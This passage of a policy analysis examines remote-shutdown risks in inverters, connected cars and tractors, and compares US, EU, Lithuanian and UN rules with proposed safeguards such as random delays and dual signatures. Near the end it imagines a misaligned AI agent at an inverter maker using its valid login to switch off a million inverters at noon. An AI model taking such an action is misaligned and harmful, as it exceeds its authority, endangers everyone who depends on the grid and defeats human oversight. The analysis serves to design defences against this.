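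Dormant code is the hardest case because it needs no command at the time of the attack, so a gatekeeper has nothing to block. The protected core is the only safeguard here that would still limit the damage as it happened, because the code could cut the power only through the core, which would apply the same random delay as to any other request. The core is therefore the most valuable part of the proposal, but it is hard to add to inverters already on roofs because it depends partly on the hardware.

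In practice, the inverter maker or its chip supplier would write the core, so an independent laboratory would need to study that code closely. This is more realistic than studying every update, because the core can be small and should seldom change.

### Slower fixes

Each of these checks also delays good updates. If a maker sends a security fix to 1 percent of its fleet each hour, the average machine waits about two days. If a regulator first takes 30 days to approve the fix, the average wait rises to about 32 days. Davidson and colleagues would require official approval for updates that affect the core, but they set no deadline for that approval.

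Delaying the release of a security update is less dangerous than rolling it out slowly over the same period, because attackers can't compare the old and new firmware to find the flaw until the first machines have the update. They may still find it in other ways, and AI tools are making that faster.

A faster process for urgent fixes would help. Drivers couldn't safely have waited a month for Jeep's repair in 2025, for example. But a hostile maker could label its own update urgent. A reasonable compromise would let urgent updates skip the approval but not the staged rollout, and would never let them change the core.

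### Moving the concentration of control

A central intermediary can become as attractive a target as the makers it supervises. Based on DNV's figures, the estimate that gave 26 GW for Huawei comes to about 80 GW for all makers in Europe at noon on a clear summer day. Ten Trusted Entities of equal size would each control 8 GW, more than twice the 3 GW reserve. Keeping each one below 3 GW would take roughly 27 of equal size, but a real market would probably have a few large companies and many small ones.

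Having many intermediaries creates a different problem, because each sees only part of an attack. If 27 of them each allowed a maker to switch off 0.5 GW every five minutes, a maker that sent orders through all of them could switch off 13.5 GW in the first five minutes. To prevent this, they would have to share one limit. Davidson and colleagues propose that the Commission write common rules, which every Trusted Entity must apply "without deviation", but a mistake in those rules would affect all of them at once.

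A better answer would be to require two signatures, so that an inverter would obey an important order only if both the maker and the Trusted Entity had signed it. If an intruder had a 1 percent chance of breaking into each, and the break-ins were independent, the chance of getting into both would be 0.01 percent. An intruder in the Trusted Entity alone could still block security fixes and restart orders, but couldn't shut anything down. The proposal doesn't include such a rule, and it lets regulators issue emergency instructions that Trusted Entities must carry out immediately. Those instructions would also need a second signature, or someone who stole a regulator's credentials could bypass the maker.

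## What have governments required, and what do the rules leave open?

The strictest rules of 2026 are origin rules, which exclude a product because of where it was made or who made it. They don't require a protected core, random delays or a second signature. Function rules set conditions on the remote link or the software, regardless of who makes the product.

### The US listing of inverters and robots

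On 28 July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced inverters and "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which identifies equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. New models of listed equipment cannot get the FCC authorisation they need for sale in the United States.

The agencies gave two reasons for listing inverters. Dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy, and the remote connection could let foreign firms switch inverters off, collect data or enable a cyberattack. Neither reason depends on hidden radios like those described in the 2025 Reuters report. The agencies also feared that someone could "remotely commandeer" foreign robots.

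The listing applies "regardless of the nationality of the producer". An American company that builds its inverters in Japan is therefore covered, while a foreign company with a factory in the United States may not be, according to the law firm Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. To count as domestic, an inverter must be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65 percent of its component cost, rising to 75 percent in 2029. These requirements are a poor test of who can control an inverter, because the communication module may be a small part of the cost. An inverter could therefore pass with a foreign module that connects to a foreign server.

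On 20 August, the FCC (2026) narrowed the listing to inverters that feed the public grid and have or can accept a wired or wireless remote connection. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had reasoned that an inverter that can't connect to the grid can do only local harm. The change brings the listing closer to the actual danger. The same revision exempted inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit, because Congress and the president had treated these as domestic products. The credit bars substantial help from certain foreign companies but doesn't involve checking the remote link.

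Other makers can ask for a "Conditional Approval" from the Department of War or, for inverters only, the Department of Homeland Security. Fenwick reports that applicants must disclose their owners and suppliers and submit a "detailed, time-bound plan" to start or expand production in the United States. Such a plan would reduce dependence on imports but would do little to stop a maker from misusing its servers.

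Models that already had authorisation may stay on sale and in use. A listing would normally also prohibit changes to their software, which would have left known flaws in old inverters unfixed. The FCC therefore allows updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. This is sensible, but foreign makers can still replace the firmware of every inverter they have already sold. If the FCC let the permission lapse, an inverter bought in 2026 could spend most of its working life without security fixes.

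The robot listing covers machines that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, move over the ground, sense their surroundings and connect to a network. It excludes connected cars and fixed industrial robots. A driverless tractor made abroad might meet the definition, since Fenwick lists no exclusion for farm machinery.

### The US rule on connected cars

In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule restricting car technology from suppliers tied to China or Russia. It covers two functions, communication with the outside world and automated driving. Starting with model year 2027, carmakers may not sell new cars in the United States if a company owned by, controlled by or subject to the direction of China or Russia supplied the software for either function. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers with sufficiently close ties to either country may not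 sell connected cars in the United States at all, even if they build them there.

The rule fits the problem better than the inverter listing because it takes into account who supplies the link as well as where a factory is. But it covers only road vehicles that weigh up to 10,000 pounds, so it wouldn't protect buyers of Chinese city buses, which are heavier, or Chinese tractors, which aren't built mainly for public roads. It also doesn't limit what an American, Japanese or German carmaker can do to its own cars.

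### EU money and Chinese inverters

The European Commission restricted funding instead of sales. In April 2026 it adopted guidance that bars EU money from projects using inverters from four "high-risk" countries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). The ban includes loans from the European Investment Bank, and ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* reports that it also covers the converters in battery storage. The Commission needed no new law because its financial rules already let it attach security conditions to funding.

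Developers had little time to react. The first press reports of the ban appeared on about 23 April. According to the law firm CMS's *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters*, a project already planned with high-risk inverters could keep its funding only if the Commission was notified by 1 May and the project was ready for approval by 1 November. Investors and the solar industry asked for more time, but the Commission kept the November date, Euronews' *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported in September.

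That deadline has now passed. Sources disagree about what April 2027 marks. Pacheco (2026), in *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*, reports that all new contracts will have to include the restrictions from then, with some exceptions on political or security grounds. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) instead gives it as the date for off-grid installations. The IEA's commentary noted that the Commission had not yet published the exact scope, which may explain the disagreement.

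As of December 2026, a European household or company can still buy a Chinese inverter with its own money. The revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed on 20 January 2026 could lead to a broader ban. PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers* reports that the revision could force operators to remove equipment already installed. The original proposal would have let the Commission designate whole countries as sources of risk and then exclude suppliers with ties to them from essential infrastructure.

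A September draft of the revised EU Cybersecurity Act shifted the focus from countries to individual suppliers, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). By the end of November, member states had reportedly given up naming countries because they feared Chinese trade retaliation (*Cybersecurity Act*, Le Monde Informatique, 2026; Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, 2026; both citing Politico). Regulators would still be able to ban equipment from particular companies. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the retreat problematic. The revision is not yet law, and the funding ban still applies by country.

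A list of companies could be fairer than a list of countries, since it could spare a Chinese maker that gives up its remote access. It would also be harder to enforce, because regulators would have to find out who writes each product's firmware and who runs its server. As with Deye and Solarman, the brand name may not reveal who does either.

### Lithuania's limit on access

Lithuanian law prohibits remote control of solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts by companies from countries that Lithuania considers a threat, including China. Owners can still use Chinese inverters if the maker's remote access is blocked. The rules have applied to new sites since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026, and the IEA notes that some older sites need new equipment to comply.

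The law still depends partly on a maker's origin, because a German or American maker may keep its access. It also leaves out homes, since a typical 8-kilowatt rooftop system is far below the limit, although 100,000 of them could together supply 800 megawatts. The law also does not stop dormant code in an update that the owner installs by hand.

China applies a related principle at home. Its rules, revised in 2024, require operators to keep the control systems of power plants and grids on dedicated networks, separated from the internet. This supports the view that limiting remote control is ordinary caution, not an insult to foreign suppliers. The rules don't show that China also stops inverter makers from reaching rooftop systems through their own clouds, which remains unconfirmed.

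### UN rules for vehicles

Carmakers must meet UN Regulations 155 and 156 to sell in the countries that apply them, including EU members and Japan. The EU has required both for all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024. The United States doesn't use the UN approval system.

Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks from design until after the sale. It has to look for attacks on its vehicles and report to the authority at least once a year. An annex lists threats the carmaker must consider, including staff who abuse their access to its servers.

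Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to protect updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle type has, and check whether a change affects anything the authority approved. Before an update, the carmaker must tell the owner what will change. If the installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. An update must not run while the vehicle is being driven if that could be dangerous.

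These conditions would help against faults like Jeep's in 2025, though they might not have caught that one, because the Jeeps often drove normally for a while after the update was installed. Under both regulations, authorities mainly examine a carmaker's procedures and don't study the code of every update. Neither regulation limits how many vehicles a carmaker may update or stop at once.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

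The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products with software, including inverters and tractors. Cars and buses are exempt because they have their own approval system. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and attacks that exploit flaws in their products. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of one and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available or, for a severe incident, within a month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

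Cybersecurity will become a condition of sale in the EU from December 2027 (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Makers will have to protect products against unauthorised access and fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Where it makes sense for the product, security updates must install automatically by default, but the owner must be able to refuse or postpone them easily.

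The Act's rules clearly help owners whose maker is careless, but automatic updates could make things worse if the maker is hostile. The right to refuse updates helps only owners who know there is something to refuse. The Act deals mainly with access that the maker did not authorise. A deliberate lock like Deye's is not obviously an exploited flaw or a security incident, so a maker might not have to report it.

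### Owners' rights to repair and alter software

Repair rules give owners some of the control over their machines that manufacturers otherwise keep. US copyright law generally forbids breaking a software lock, but since 2015 an exemption, renewed in 2024, has let owners of cars and tractors do so to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify their machines. The exemption doesn't require manufacturers to provide any tools, and it doesn't let other companies sell tools for breaking the locks.

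The FTC's proposed settlement with Deere would require the company to provide repair tools, but as last reported it still needed a judge's approval. Even with those tools, farmers couldn't install their own software, and Deere would keep its remote access.

Laws that give more people remote access to machines for repair can make those machines less secure. In 2020, voters in Massachusetts approved a law requiring carmakers to open their vehicles' wireless data systems to owners and independent workshops. In June 2023, NHTSA told carmakers not to comply, because attackers might use that access to interfere with steering or brakes remotely. Two months later it accepted a compromise in which the workshop connects over a short-range link such as Bluetooth. The same compromise would suit tractors and inverters, because it would let someone nearby repair a machine without giving anyone a way to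 stop a million of them.

### Security officials, makers and developers

The Commission faces "concrete risks that require immediate mitigation", a spokesperson said in pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). An EU official told reporters that the assessment used both classified and public evidence from several member states. Outsiders can't evaluate the classified part. The official also said that, in the worst case, the four countries might be able to cause blackouts. Erika Langerova, a Prague energy researcher, called the ban "basic risk management, not protectionism" in PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters*.

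The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU replied that Chinese inverters have been reliable and that treating an ordinary product as a geopolitical threat distorts competition. European makers, who stand to gain from the ban, welcomed it. ESMC (2026) said Western makers could already supply every part of the market at competitive prices. SolarPower Europe, whose members include developers, took a middle position, arguing in New Energy World that industrial policy and cybersecurity need separate approaches.

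Switching from Chinese inverters appears to add little to the cost of large plants. The Commission estimates the increase at less than 2 percent of a project's cost. The IEA reached nearly the same result, using a price difference of $13 a kilowatt and a total cost of $760 a kilowatt. For a 100-megawatt plant, that is about $1.3 million on top of $76 million. The $13 is the difference between prices in Europe and prices in China. Chinese makers may charge more abroad than at home, so switching could add less than this. An S&P Global analyst expects European inverters to cost only 10 to 20 percent more than Chinese ones.

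Estimates for homes vary more. The IEA expects systems with ordinary string inverters to cost 3 to 4 percent more, and those with microinverters or hybrid inverters about 20 percent more. For a 5 kilowatt system costing $5,000, that adds up to $200 with string inverters and about $1,000 with the other types. Wood Mackenzie's *Ban on inverters from high-risk countries, led by China, to affect 14%* puts the increase at 2 to 8 percent for all kinds of project. Most households don't receive EU funding, so they would face these costs only under a wider ban.

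Delay may matter more than price. In a later forecast, *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment by up to 6%* (2026), Wood Mackenzie expects the EU to install 3 percent less solar and storage between 2027 and 2030 because of the funding limits. The reduction would be at least 5 percent in central and eastern Europe, where more projects depend on EU money, according to Energy Global's *Wood Mackenzie*. Factories outside the high-risk countries should be able to supply Europe with more than 150 GW of inverters a year by the end of 2027, more than it needs. But developers in the region told Wood Mackenzie that the right models were hard to get locally.

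Jan Krčmář, who heads the Czech Solar Association, predicted a much larger fall, of "at least two-thirds of installations" over the next one to three years, according to *Analysis-EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* by Abnett, Twidale and Chestney. Huawei is a member of his association, which opposes the ban. His figure is hard to reconcile with a regional loss of around 5 percent, unless Czech projects depend on EU money far more than their neighbours' do. His objection to the speed of the ban is more convincing. He told S&P Global that he understood the reasons for the ban but would have preferred to phase it in after a study of each country.

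### Machines already on the roof

The funding limits will hardly change who can remotely access Europe's inverters by 2030. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the limits will move 4 to 5 GW of demand a year away from Chinese makers. S&P Global puts European demand at about 60 GW a year, and Chinese makers supply around 80 percent of it, or 48 GW. Even if every affected project switched, Chinese makers would still sell roughly 43 GW a year, on top of the inverters they have already sold. EU officials acknowledge that existing equipment remains a problem and call the limits a "first step".

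A complete ban on new sales would also work slowly. If inverters last 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, owners would replace a third of them in five years. Huawei could still switch off about 17 of the estimated 26 GW at noon on a summer day. The real figure would probably be higher, because much of Europe's solar capacity is only a few years old. Removing working inverters would be faster, but owners or the public would have to pay for the replacements.

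The table shows how far each rule covers these older machines, manufacturers from the country or bloc that wrote the rule, and misuse of valid access by people or AI systems.

| Rule | Machines already in use | Home-country makers | Insider or AI agent with valid access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inverter listing | Stay in use and keep receiving updates | Exempt if production is domestic enough | Not covered |
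| US connected-car rule | Not covered | Must avoid Chinese and Russian suppliers, keep their own access | Not covered |
| EU funding limits | Not covered | Exempt | Not covered |
| Lithuania's access limits | Covered above 100 kilowatts | Exempt | Covered only if the access is from a listed country |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Older vehicle types mostly not covered | Covered | Makers must assess the risk, with no limit on commands |
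| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties only | Covered | Some protection through general security duties |

### Trusted makers and valid logins

A manufacturer's home country matters when the risk is a government order to misuse remote access, because a European company wouldn't receive such an order from Beijing. For this reason, Hobhouse considers the risk from dependence on China unacceptable, given how often states now use such dependence against each other.

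But a company's origin is a poor guide to how well it guards its signing key, and five of the eleven makers whose inverters could exceed Europe's 3 GW reserve are not Chinese. If the rules succeed, these five will sell more inverters and control larger fleets. That would make them more attractive targets, but the funding ban doesn't require them to improve their security. The governments of trusted countries could also order a maker to disable machines abroad, a risk that foreign buyers of American or European equipment have reason to consider.

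An insider or a misaligned AI system at a trusted maker would be even harder for these rules to stop. Suppose an AI agent that manages updates for a European inverter company orders a million inverters to stop at noon. The agent's login is valid, and the company isn't on any list of restricted suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act would require the company to send its first warning within 24 hours, but the grid would have recovered or failed long before that deadline. The Act's general duty to secure the product might have led the company to restrict the agent beforehand, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve such an order.

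Governments can already close this gap for new inverters through grid connection rules, which set how any manufacturer's inverters must respond to abnormal voltage. Hawaii used such rules to require that inverters stay connected during brief disturbances and accept remote upgrades. The same rules could require either a random delay or an independent party's approval before any mass shutdown. That requirement would apply whether the command came from a Chinese maker under orders, someone using a key stolen from a German maker, or an AI agent with a valid login.
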